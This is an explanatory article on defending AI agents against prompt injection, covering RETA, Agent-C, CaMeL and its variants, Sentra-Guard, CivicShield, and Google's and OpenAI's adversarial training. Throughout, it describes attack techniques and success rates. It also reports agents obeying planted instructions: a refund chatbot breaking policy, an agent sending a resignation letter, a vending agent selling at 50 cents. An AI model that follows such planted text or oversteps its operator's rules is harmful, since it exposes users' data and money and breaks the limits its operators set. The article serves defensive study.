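He et al. propose a defence called RETA, which compares the agent's next action with the user's request. The attacker can rewrite the retrieved text but not the request. Before each tool call, the model must write out its reasoning, identify anything in the latest record meant to redirect it, and check that the planned call follows from the request alone.

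Suppose a customer asks an assistant to find reviews of a kettle, and one review contains an instruction to send her address to a stranger. Sending the address has nothing to do with finding reviews, however the reviewer words the instruction, so the model can reject the action without deciding whether the review looks suspicious.

Training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model learns to manipulate an unprotected agent. It earns one reward for success and another for using an unfamiliar strategy. To measure unfamiliarity, the software keeps a dictionary of 32 basic strategies and updates it every 50 training steps. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains each new attack, and the second reward is

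r = 1 − (e − 1) / 4,

where e is the rating. An attack the dictionary explains completely earns nothing, and one it can't explain earns 1. The attacking model therefore has less reason to repeat itself.

In the second stage, the defended model trains on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's task and for sound reasoning. Without the reward for completing the user's task, the model could learn to stop work whenever it met something odd.

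On Qwen3-4B, the six adaptive attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases on average, compared with 32.1% without a defence and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign, the next best defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 3.8%, compared with 14.2% without a defence. The most effective attack, a model-guided search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, succeeded in 7.5% of cases on Qwen3-4B.

Both parts of the method seem to contribute. A version trained only on static attacks failed in 50% of cases against that same search. Training on the generated attacks lowered the failure rate to 17.5%, and the full method, with reasoning and the separate rewards, lowered it to 7.5%.

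However, the 7.5% rate represents only three successful attacks in 40 cases, and the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The search had 200 queries per case, a quarter of what Nasr and colleagues allowed. He and colleagues gave it a description of what an attacker could observe about the target, but not of how RETA works. Information about how the defence works made a large difference to the attack on MELON, so the next test of RETA should include it.

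RETA also more than doubled the time per task on Qwen3-4B in all four AgentDojo environments. The agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the unprotected model's 61.9%. Under adaptive attack, it completed 55.8%, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign's agent.

He and colleagues examined the remaining failures. Sometimes the model correctly wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. In other cases it rejected information that the user's task required, such as a detail it was supposed to copy from a document.

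RETA also assumes that the user is honest. That assumption suits a personal assistant reading a stranger's email, but not a shop's chatbot when the customer is the attacker. If the customer asks for an undeserved refund, paying it is consistent with the request.

### A 1% chance, 100 times

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The formula for false alarms over several records applies here too. If each of n attempts has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

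1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 95% after 299 attempts. If a better defence lowers p to 0.1%, the chance after 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%.

In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 2.7% to 0.3%. That is a useful improvement against an attacker with a single attempt, but at 0.3%, 500 independent attempts would still give a 78% chance of at least one success. The formula also explains part of the difference between the static and search columns in the table, since the search could try up to 800 texts and needed only one to work.

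Attempts are rarely independent, though. When CAISI repeated attacks for five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success. Success rates differed widely between the goals, and repeating an attack doesn't help much when the model almost always refuses.

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chance on a randomly chosen task is about 43%, so using the average overstates the risk from repeating the same attack. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, because the success rate p rises as the attempts continue.

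An attacker can also attack many people once each. At two cents each, 10,000 payments like the one in the bunq demonstration would cost €200. If every recipient asked the assistant about recent transactions and 1% of the attacks worked, about 100 customers would see the false message.

### Are the researchers' attackers realistic?

Some of the experiments assumed access or a budget that criminals don't have. Gradient search needs the model's weights, which an outsider can't get for a commercial chatbot. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors with model-guided search, they gave the attacking model each detector's confidence score, which most operators would keep private. They also set aside the cost of the attacks, because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all.

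Attackers didn't need full access to the model, however. Against RPO, reinforcement learning without access to the weights did slightly better than gradient search with access. He and colleagues used six adaptive attacks, all of which relied only on the agent's visible behaviour. Those with a stated query limit allowed 80 to 260 queries per case. Successful searches by Nasr and colleagues typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

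The human results are a better test, because the participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 cases that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt each case and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

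The participants could still watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outside attacker usually can't. How much an attacker can observe depends on the service. Anyone can open an account with a bank or shop, test messages on its chatbot and at least see the replies, but a hospital's internal assistant is harder to practise on.

A larger competition tested 13 leading models in simulated tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people produced 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats, a rate of about 3%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that every model failed at least once, some much more often than others, and that more capable models weren't always safer. Most models ran with reasoning mode switched off, so operators who leave it on may get different results.

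Attackers may also be able to develop their attacks on a different system from the one they target. CAISI found that attacks which worked on more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but rarely the other way round. Chang and colleagues forged the markers used by open models, whose formats are public, and used them against commercial models whose formats are secret. On AgentDojo, this raised the success rate against Grok-3 from 8.2% to as much as 37.0%. An attacker could therefore do most of the testing on another model, where the target's operator can't see the failed attempts.

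These results answer much of the objection. An operator shouldn't expect a criminal to match the 90% success rates, particularly if the service limits repeated attempts and reveals little about its defences. But people and programs with much less access also defeated the defences, so the static figures are no more realistic than those rates. Developers now repeat the human tests regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, lists six rounds of the larger competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

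Neither Nasr and colleagues nor He and colleagues attacked defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left them out because planted text can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of their cases. They also warn that such defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read a document before it knows what to do next.

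## Can the damage from a successful attack be limited by design?

Attackers will sometimes manipulate the model. Operators who allow for this may still use filters and well-trained models, but they also restrict what a manipulated model can do, for example by making the agent plan before it reads outside text.

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that there is "a good chance" that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. Training and filters can make an attack less likely, but some risk will remain, so he advises operators to limit the harm with safeguards that don't depend on a model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

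This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof. Fortune (2025) reports that even OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to be more hopeful, compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has eliminated either.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares a support chatbot to an employee who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the employee or make threats, so the payment software should limit how much any one employee can give away. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a person in the same job would need.

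### What should a refund chatbot be able to do?

Suppose the shop with the leaking kettle connects its chatbot to a payment tool that accepts any amount and any card. David C suggests judging such a tool by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it. Here, the attacker could keep sending the shop's money to their own card until someone noticed.

Least privilege means giving the chatbot only the access its current task needs. The shop could replace the payment tool with one that accepts only an order number. Ordinary software would then look up the price and the original card, check the thirty-day limit and refuse to refund the same order twice. Nobody could get the model to change the amount or the card, because the model would no longer supply them. A dishonest customer might still get an undeserved refund, but only for something they had bought.

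The same principle applies to what the chatbot can read. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives the example of an attacker who tricks a data-lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. If the shop's lookup tool returns only the item, price and delivery date, the model has no full record to send.

The refund software must also verify who is asking. A chatbot that asks for a name and accepts the answer leaves the model to judge the customer's identity. The shop's server can instead store the customer's number when she logs in and attach it to every tool call. Before paying, the refund software compares that number with the one on the order. If she claims to be her neighbour, the model may accept the claim, but the software will still refuse to refund the neighbour's order. For customers who can't log in, ordinary software can send a code to an address already on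 file. Meta's support tool lacked this kind of address check.

### The confused deputy

Some operators give a chatbot a service account, a login for software rather than for a person, with access to every order. A customer who can't open her neighbour's order herself may then be able to see it by asking the chatbot. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act on their behalf.

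*Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster Beede presented at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, describes a month of simulated attacks on two assistants that employees used through the workplace chat service Slack. One, Saturday, handled IT and security, and the other, DevBot, helped programmers. Both acted through service accounts with excessive access instead of using the permissions of the employee who made the request.

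Conversations between several employees caused another leak. An assistant confused the participants and revealed Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other people. When n people can read a conversation, the safest rule is to share only what all of them may see. If Pᵢ is the set of records that person i may open, the assistant should use only

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

Beede also found that access to the code-hosting service GitHub continued after a user had explicitly disconnected it. In another attack, an assistant posted a phishing message in a channel that all staff could read. The poster covers only two assistants, so it doesn't show how common these faults are.

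The shop can avoid the service account by giving the chatbot a temporary pass that opens only the logged-in customer's orders and expires when the chat ends. A customer who manipulates the chatbot can then open only what she could already open on the website. However, the pass doesn't protect a customer from instructions written by other people. If a stranger's review contains an instruction to change her delivery address, the chatbot has her permission to change it. The shop therefore also has to limit what the chatbot can do after reading a stranger's text.

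Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in conventional software by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he doubts that anyone can fix the confusion. An operator can still limit what a confused model is authorised to do.

### Separating outside text and controlling what leaves

Suppose the courier's delivery note for the kettle contains a planted instruction. The shop could have a second model, with no tools, read the note and choose one of three answers: damaged, undamaged or unclear. The model that requests refunds would receive only that answer. A free-text summary could repeat the planted instruction, but the three fixed answers can't. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, so the refund software shouldn't rely on it alone.

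The shop can also restrict where information goes. The software could send emails only to the customer's address on file and remove links to other websites from the chatbot's replies. Blocking every other route would still leave email, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a manipulated agent could put private data in a plausible email. The software therefore has to check which data each email contains and who will receive it.

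ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which OpenAI designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI says it then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the assistant to find another way.

The shop can delay costly actions to leave time to reverse a mistake. It could hold each refund for a day and cancel it if a later check found a problem, although honest customers would also have to wait. It can't take back a customer's address after sending it to a stranger, so irreversible actions need stricter checks beforehand.

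### Turning a refund policy into a formal condition

Some refund policies are more complicated than a single payment tool can enforce. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a program that checks each proposed tool call against formal rules before the call runs. In one of their examples, the written policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. For an order o and a payment method m, the condition is

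m = original(o) or m is a gift card.

When the model proposes a refund, Agent-C looks up how the customer paid and adds the proposed call to a record of the earlier calls. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, then checks whether the extended record can still satisfy every rule. If it can, the refund goes ahead; otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error instead of running the call.

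The record also lets Agent-C enforce the order of actions. For example, before the chatbot looks up order o at time t, it must have identified the order's owner:

lookup(o) at t ⇒ there is a time t′ < t at which the chatbot identified owner(o).

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. In one shop scenario, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though the policy in its system prompt prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human employee.

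The table shows the results for the shop, which had 115 ordinary tasks and 17 in which the customer wanted something forbidden. Kamath and colleagues counted an ordinary task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. They counted an attack as successful if the agent broke a rule and carried out the harmful task.

| Model | Ordinary tasks: rules followed, without Agent-C | Ordinary tasks: rules followed, with Agent-C | Ordinary tasks completed, without Agent-C | Ordinary tasks completed, with Agent-C | Attacks successful, without Agent-C | Attacks successful, with Agent-C |
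|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% | 0% |

On the 50 ordinary airline tasks, completion rose from 42.0% to 43.5% for Claude and from 38.0% to 42.8% for GPT-5. Agent-C again achieved full compliance and prevented all the attacks, but the agents still failed more than half of the ordinary tasks.

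The perfect scores are less surprising than they look because Agent-C enforced the same policies that Kamath and colleagues used to measure compliance, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent broke a rule. The results show that the software enforces its rules, but not that the rules cover every kind of harm. Some of the gain in completed tasks also comes from how completion was defined, since an agent got no credit for a task if it broke a rule along the way.

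Even so, the rules worked much better than asking another model to judge. With Qwen3-32B in the shop, a judge model called DynaGuard raised compliance to only 77.1%, and the agent completed 9.6% of ordinary tasks. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary shop or airline task, compared with 333 seconds without any checks.

Unlike RETA, Agent-C doesn't depend on the customer being honest. The refund condition applies to every refund, whether the request came from the customer or from a planted review.

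### Who writes the rules?

Somebody at the shop has to write the rules in Agent-C's formal language, and the developers of its tools have to provide functions that look up facts such as the original payment method. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the written policies into rules. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the translated rules gave the same results as handwritten ones on ordinary shop tasks, with full compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed. That is encouraging, but the comparison didn't include customers trying to exploit a mistake in the translation.

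The published refund condition shows how easily such a mistake could arise. The written policy requires an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless another rule or the refund software checked who owned the card, a customer could send the refund to somebody else's gift card without breaking the formal rule.

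The shop's rule about identity has a different weakness. It accepts an email address, or a name and postcode, as proof of who a customer is. Agent-C can make sure that the chatbot always asks for these details, but an impostor may know them too, so the policy would be too weak even if it were translated perfectly.

People who know the refund policy should therefore review the formal rules with the programmers, and someone has to update the rules whenever the policy changes. Recording the tool calls that the software refuses is also useful. David C notes that attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed calls may give an early warning.

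### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Agent-C checks individual actions, while CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, controls how the agent decides on them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models.

Suppose the customer asks the chatbot to read the courier's note, refund the kettle if it arrived damaged, and email her a confirmation. CaMeL gives this request, without the note, to a planning model, which writes a short program that fetches the order, gets the kettle's condition from the note, issues a refund if the kettle was damaged, and sends the email.

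An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the note, it passes it to a second model that has no tools. The second model returns "damaged", and the interpreter stores that answer without showing the note to the planning model. An instruction in the note to send the customer's address to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no such step.

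The design guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, but the text can still influence which of the planned steps the interpreter carries out. For example, a false note could trigger the refund by making the second model answer "damaged". It could also supply a false value, such as the email address for the confirmation if the program took that address from the note.

To deal with false values, the interpreter labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. New values inherit the labels of the data used to produce them. Security policies check these labels before each tool call. A policy might block any payment to a card number that came from an email, or stop the software from sending an order record to anyone but the customer.

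Rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker add a step to the program, because CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But CaMeL trusts the user's request, since the planning model uses it to write the program. A dishonest customer could ask for a refund she wasn't owed and get a program that paid it. A shop using CaMeL would still need fixed refund conditions like those in Agent-C.

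### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Outside researchers have found that CaMeL stops nearly every attack in their tests but also prevents many ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of the attempts without security policies and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the completion rate fell from 70.8% to 37.5% when the policies were switched on.

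GPT-5.2 resisted all 231 attacks in the test runs that finished with the policies on, and 239 of 240 with them off. The policies therefore added little protection in this test, because separating the plan from untrusted text had already stopped almost every attack. An attacker who knew about the design might concentrate on false values, and the policies would matter more against those.

*AgentSys* (2026) reports a similar loss with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5% to 30.0%. Both this comparison and the one by Garby and colleagues come from researchers presenting alternatives to CaMeL. However, Nikolaou and colleagues, who extend CaMeL, also found that it completed only 49 of 97 ordinary tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

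Planning has drawbacks even without security policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with no policies in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The planning model has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers must describe the format of every output in advance. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average, which suggests that the loss may shrink as models improve.

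Some of these failures happen after the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before any tool runs. If a shop required a manager's approval before large refunds, CaMeLoT could reject a program with no approval step and return it to the planning model for correction. It can also require a later step, such as closing every support ticket the agent opens. In one test it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed most of those plans to break rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison mainly shows what CaMeLoT adds.

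### Gaps in CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Suppose the shop uses one agent to read delivery notes, another to make payments and a third to coordinate them. If the coordinator copies text from a note into its request to the payment agent, the payment agent treats that text as a trusted instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details over Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents followed their original plans. The third received the planted instruction as part of its request and wrote a plan that also emailed the details to an outsider.

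Their solution, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately, so the payment agent's planning model never receives the text of the note. They tested it on 949 attack cases with each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so these attacks may be too weak to test the best models.

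Garby and colleagues found another gap, in how the interpreter labels values. Suppose a program sets a marker called "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret. The marker reveals that the customer has a high balance, and the program could send it to anyone. This is a flaw in the guarantee rather than evidence of a theft, since the planning model would first have to write such a program.

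### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

A shop can write rules for refunds because most refunds follow the same few steps, but other tasks depend on information the agent doesn't have yet. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send them $50. The assistant has to use text from a website to decide where to send money, which a strict policy forbids.

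Their own agent, Randori, lets the planning model approve a particular use of outside data before the agent reads anything. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking attempts with its protections on, twice CaMeL's rate under the same conditions. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Genuine and false requests would come from the same file, so a rule about the source of the data would apply equally to both. Without the planning model's approval, Randori blocked the false payment, but it would have blocked a genuine one too. Software could check the payee against a list of known suppliers, but a new supplier would need another check.

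Broad requests are harder still, because an assistant told to deal with someone's email might need to reply, pay a bill, accept an invitation or do nothing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents explicit instructions instead of asking them to review emails and take whatever action is needed. Explicit instructions make the agent safer, but the user has to do more of the work.

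### When a person has to approve

OpenAI also tells users to check confirmation requests carefully, but even careful users can only check what appears on the screen. De Ceukelaire's tests showed that an employee and an agent may receive different versions of the same message. Similarly, if the chatbot writes the explanation that an employee reads before approving a refund, an attacker who has manipulated the chatbot may also control that explanation. The employee should instead see details from the refund software's own records.

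Human approval can also fail when there are too many requests. If a shop makes 600 refunds a day and each check takes two minutes, approving them will take 20 staff hours a day. Staff may then stop looking closely, as they may when a detector raises too many false alarms.

If only 5% of the refunds exceed $100 and the shop checks only those, the work falls to 30 checks, or one hour a day. An attacker who learns the limit can ask for $99 several times, so the software should add up each customer's refunds and send the case to an employee when the total passes $100. People with several accounts could still get around this, so the shop might also need to watch for accounts that share a card or address.

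### Harm that needs no tool

Agent-C's rules cover the chatbot's tool calls but not what it writes to the customer. A manipulated refund chatbot could follow every payment rule and still give the customer a fraudster's telephone number. The shop could prevent this by having ordinary software insert contact details and refund amounts into replies and remove any other telephone numbers.

Medical advice is much harder to control this way. Doctronic's list of permitted drugs may stop the software from renewing a prescription for thalidomide, but it can't stop a chatbot from telling a patient to take a herbal remedy instead of their medicine. Enforcing a rule against such advice would require judging what the advice means for that patient, and a detector or another model could get that wrong.

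A clinic could limit its chatbot to passages that doctors have written and approved. The model would choose a passage but couldn't write its own advice, so an attacker couldn't make it recommend a dose that no doctor had approved. It might still choose the wrong passage, such as one giving the adult dose when a parent asks about a small child. Patients whose questions didn't match any passage would have to wait for staff.

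## Can a defence keep learning as attacks change?

Most operators want a chatbot that writes its own answers, so they still depend partly on detectors and trained models that attackers can get around. An adaptive defence is one that people keep changing while it is in use, in response to attacks they have observed or generated. Gavish (2026) argues in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve indirect prompt injection once and then move on.

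### From a new attack to a fix

A stranger might post a review that tells a shop's chatbot to give customers a false support number. The shop has to know about this kind of attack before its defence can learn from it. A customer may complain, a filter may flag the chatbot's reply, or the shop's testers may already have generated a similar attack.

The shop's security team then tests the review by adding it to a copy of the chatbot that holds only invented customer records. If the copy gives out the false number, the attack works, and the team can trace which component let it through. The test also protects the shop from reports that label harmless text as an attack.

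A detector updated on a single example may learn to recognise only that telephone number or product name. The team therefore writes variants, usually with a language model's help, that keep the attacker's goal but change the wording, the language or the attack's position in the review. It sets some aside for testing.

Next, the team chooses what to change. It can add a signature within minutes or retrain a detector within hours. Retraining the chatbot's main model takes longer, and usually only the vendor can do it. The team might instead have ordinary software remove unfamiliar telephone numbers from replies, no matter how the attack is worded.

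Before releasing the update, the team runs regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The team tests the new version on the variants it set aside, on older attacks and on ordinary customers' messages. It then releases the update to a small share of conversations and keeps the old version ready to restore in case false alarms rise. Once everyone has the update, attackers start looking for a way around it.

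Developers can do much of this learning before release by generating attacks themselves. This harms no customers, but it reveals only the attacks their methods can produce. Live traffic provides real attacks, though some may have succeeded before the defence learns from them. Software can also become stricter during a suspicious conversation, for example by suspending refunds. That may stop the attack in progress, but it doesn't improve the defence unless someone uses the conversation to develop the next version.

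### Sentra-Guard and its human reviewers

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, describe a detector designed to learn from live traffic. It translates each message into English and scores it in three ways. A trained classifier gives a score C, a comparison with stored harmful and safe messages gives R, and a general language model that has had no training on attacks gives Z. The final score is

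S = w₁C + w₂R + w₃Z,

where the weights w determine how much each part counts. The software blocks messages that score above a threshold. If a score is close to the threshold or the three parts disagree, a human reviewer decides.

When the reviewer confirms an attack, the software adds it to the stored examples, and later messages with a similar meaning receive a higher score. The update takes less than two minutes, compared with two to four hours to retrain the classifier, which has about 184 million adjustable weights. Hasan and colleagues report that adding 500 confirmed attacks raised the detection rate by 4.2% and reduced false positives by 11%.

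Hasan and colleagues also claim that the whole system is 99.98% accurate and missed only one of 24,145 attacks, or 0.004%. These figures are hard to accept. The test set was meant to be 15% of a collection called HarmBench-28K. If that collection holds 28,000 messages, as its name suggests, the test set would have only about 4,200, far fewer than the number of attacks reported. They write in one place that they reserved a second collection for testing and in another that they used it for training. They also report a 0.007% attack success rate on a set of 100 harmful prompts, where a single success would make the rate 1%.

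The benefit of the human feedback is unclear for a similar reason. A detector that already catches 99.97% of attacks can't catch 4.2% more, so the gain from the 500 additions must have been measured on a weaker version or with a different test. Hasan and colleagues mention "live testing" of the additions but describe no deployment, and they list evaluation in real use as future work. They report no test against attackers who revised their messages in response to the detector.

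The design has two other weaknesses. The software cuts each message to 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words, before classifying it, so an instruction near the end of a long email might never reach the classifier. And reviewers see only the messages that the software classifies with low confidence. If it accepts an attack with high confidence, no reviewer sees the message and the system can't learn from it. The researchers found their one missed attack because they had labelled every test message in advance, which an operator can't do with live traffic.

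### CivicShield and gradual attacks

In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes a defence for government chatbots, which may advise people on benefits, taxes and licences. The defence is meant to catch attackers who begin with ordinary questions and move towards a forbidden request over many messages. It has seven layers, including access controls, agreement between several models and escalation to human staff. Patil simulated four of them: a pattern filter, a comparison of meanings, a running risk score and a detector for unusual conversations.

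The risk score r starts at 0 and can't exceed 1. When a suspicious message arrives, the software adds

0.4da + 0.15f + 0.2e + 0.03m.

Here d measures how far the topic has moved, a measures resemblance to known attacks and e measures escalation. The value of f is 1 if the message contains a sign of manipulation and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of signs so far. Suppose d, a and e are all 0.5 in a message that contains the first sign of manipulation. The score rises by 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.38. A second message like it adds 0.41, because m is now 2. Neither message would trigger the alert alone, but their total of 0.79 passes the threshold of 0.7.

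A patient attacker can exploit the same arithmetic by sending harmless messages. In the simulation, each clearly harmless message lowers the score by 0.03, so 13 of them would cancel the effect of the first suspicious message. The attacker could also start a new conversation. Patil acknowledges that the hardest attacker to stop would explore the defence over several sessions and then use what they had learned in a new one.

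Patil ran the four layers on 716 attacks. They flagged 72.9% but blocked only 29.3%. The other flagged messages would have gone on to the model under closer monitoring, with the untested layers expected to catch whatever was harmful. The simulation blocked all 70 conversations in two categories of gradual attack, detecting them on average 41% and 57% of the way through. But Patil had generated those conversations, and generated attacks can be too easy to detect. The system flagged 70% of Patil's imitations of JailbreakBench, a public test set, but only 47% of the real one.

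The reported false positive rate of 2.9% is also misleading for conversations with several turns, where the rate was 14%. All 21 false positives among the 720 harmless cases came from these 150 conversations. Someone working through a long benefits claim would therefore be far more likely to be blocked than someone asking a single question, although CivicShield is designed to protect long conversations. The rate was this high even though the detector for unusual conversations had learned what was normal from the same 150 conversations.

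Patil's design includes an "immune memory" that would create new detectors from confirmed attacks, but the simulation did not include it. The results therefore show how the defence reacts during a conversation but give no evidence that it can learn from one attack to the next. The study also had no attackers who changed their methods in response to the defence, and no government office used the system.

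### Google's training of Gemini

Large developers have better evidence because they have retrained models that people use. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tried to stop its Gemini models from leaking private data in response to planted instructions.

The researchers created conversations in which an assistant used tools such as email and had access to invented private information. They then used attack programs to generate thousands of planted instructions that worked. To produce a safe answer to each attack, they added a warning to the prompt and kept only the answers in which the model ignored the attack and completed the user's task. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

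To test the result, they ran new searches for attacks against Gemini 2.5. The aim of each search was to find one text that would make the model leak a passport number in many different conversations. The model would send the number to the attacker's address in the email test, and write it into an event the attacker had shared in the calendar test. Gemini 2.5's training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the success rate of the best text from each search.

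| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate across the six comparisons fell from 89% to 42%. Training worked best against Beam Search, which adds random-looking strings of tokens. TAP and Actor Critic write in ordinary language, and TAP still nearly always succeeded with the calendar. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater ability to follow instructions may have offset some of the training's benefit.

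When the researchers tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had tested only these prompts. The tests covered only the core models, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

In one of those tests, the researchers combined the training with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information, and TAP's success rate with the calendar fell to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning. However, the warning could also stop a user from deliberately sending her passport number to an airline, and the researchers suspect that it would work less well against more complicated attacks.

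Google has since made this work routine. According to daily.dev's summary of Gavish's post, the company keeps a catalogue of attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public sources. It uses a tool called Simula to expand new attacks into training examples, then retrains its detectors on them. Using Simula increased its data generation by 75%. More data may help, but that figure doesn't measure how many more attacks the detectors catch.

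### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI runs a similar programme for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that tries each draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. Outsiders can't read that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

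In one example, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI can also copy techniques it sees in real attacks and put them through the same process. It gave no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much the update helped.

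OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In scenarios it had not trained on, it found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers.

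GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation that showed it the agent's tool calls, then used its attack on the real agent. It got the agent to reduce an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The software's minimum price was only 50 cents. A fixed rule against selling any item below cost would have prevented most of the loss without retraining.

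OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3. One early version found an attack in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models rely on a text's style to decide who wrote it. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model in July 2026. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

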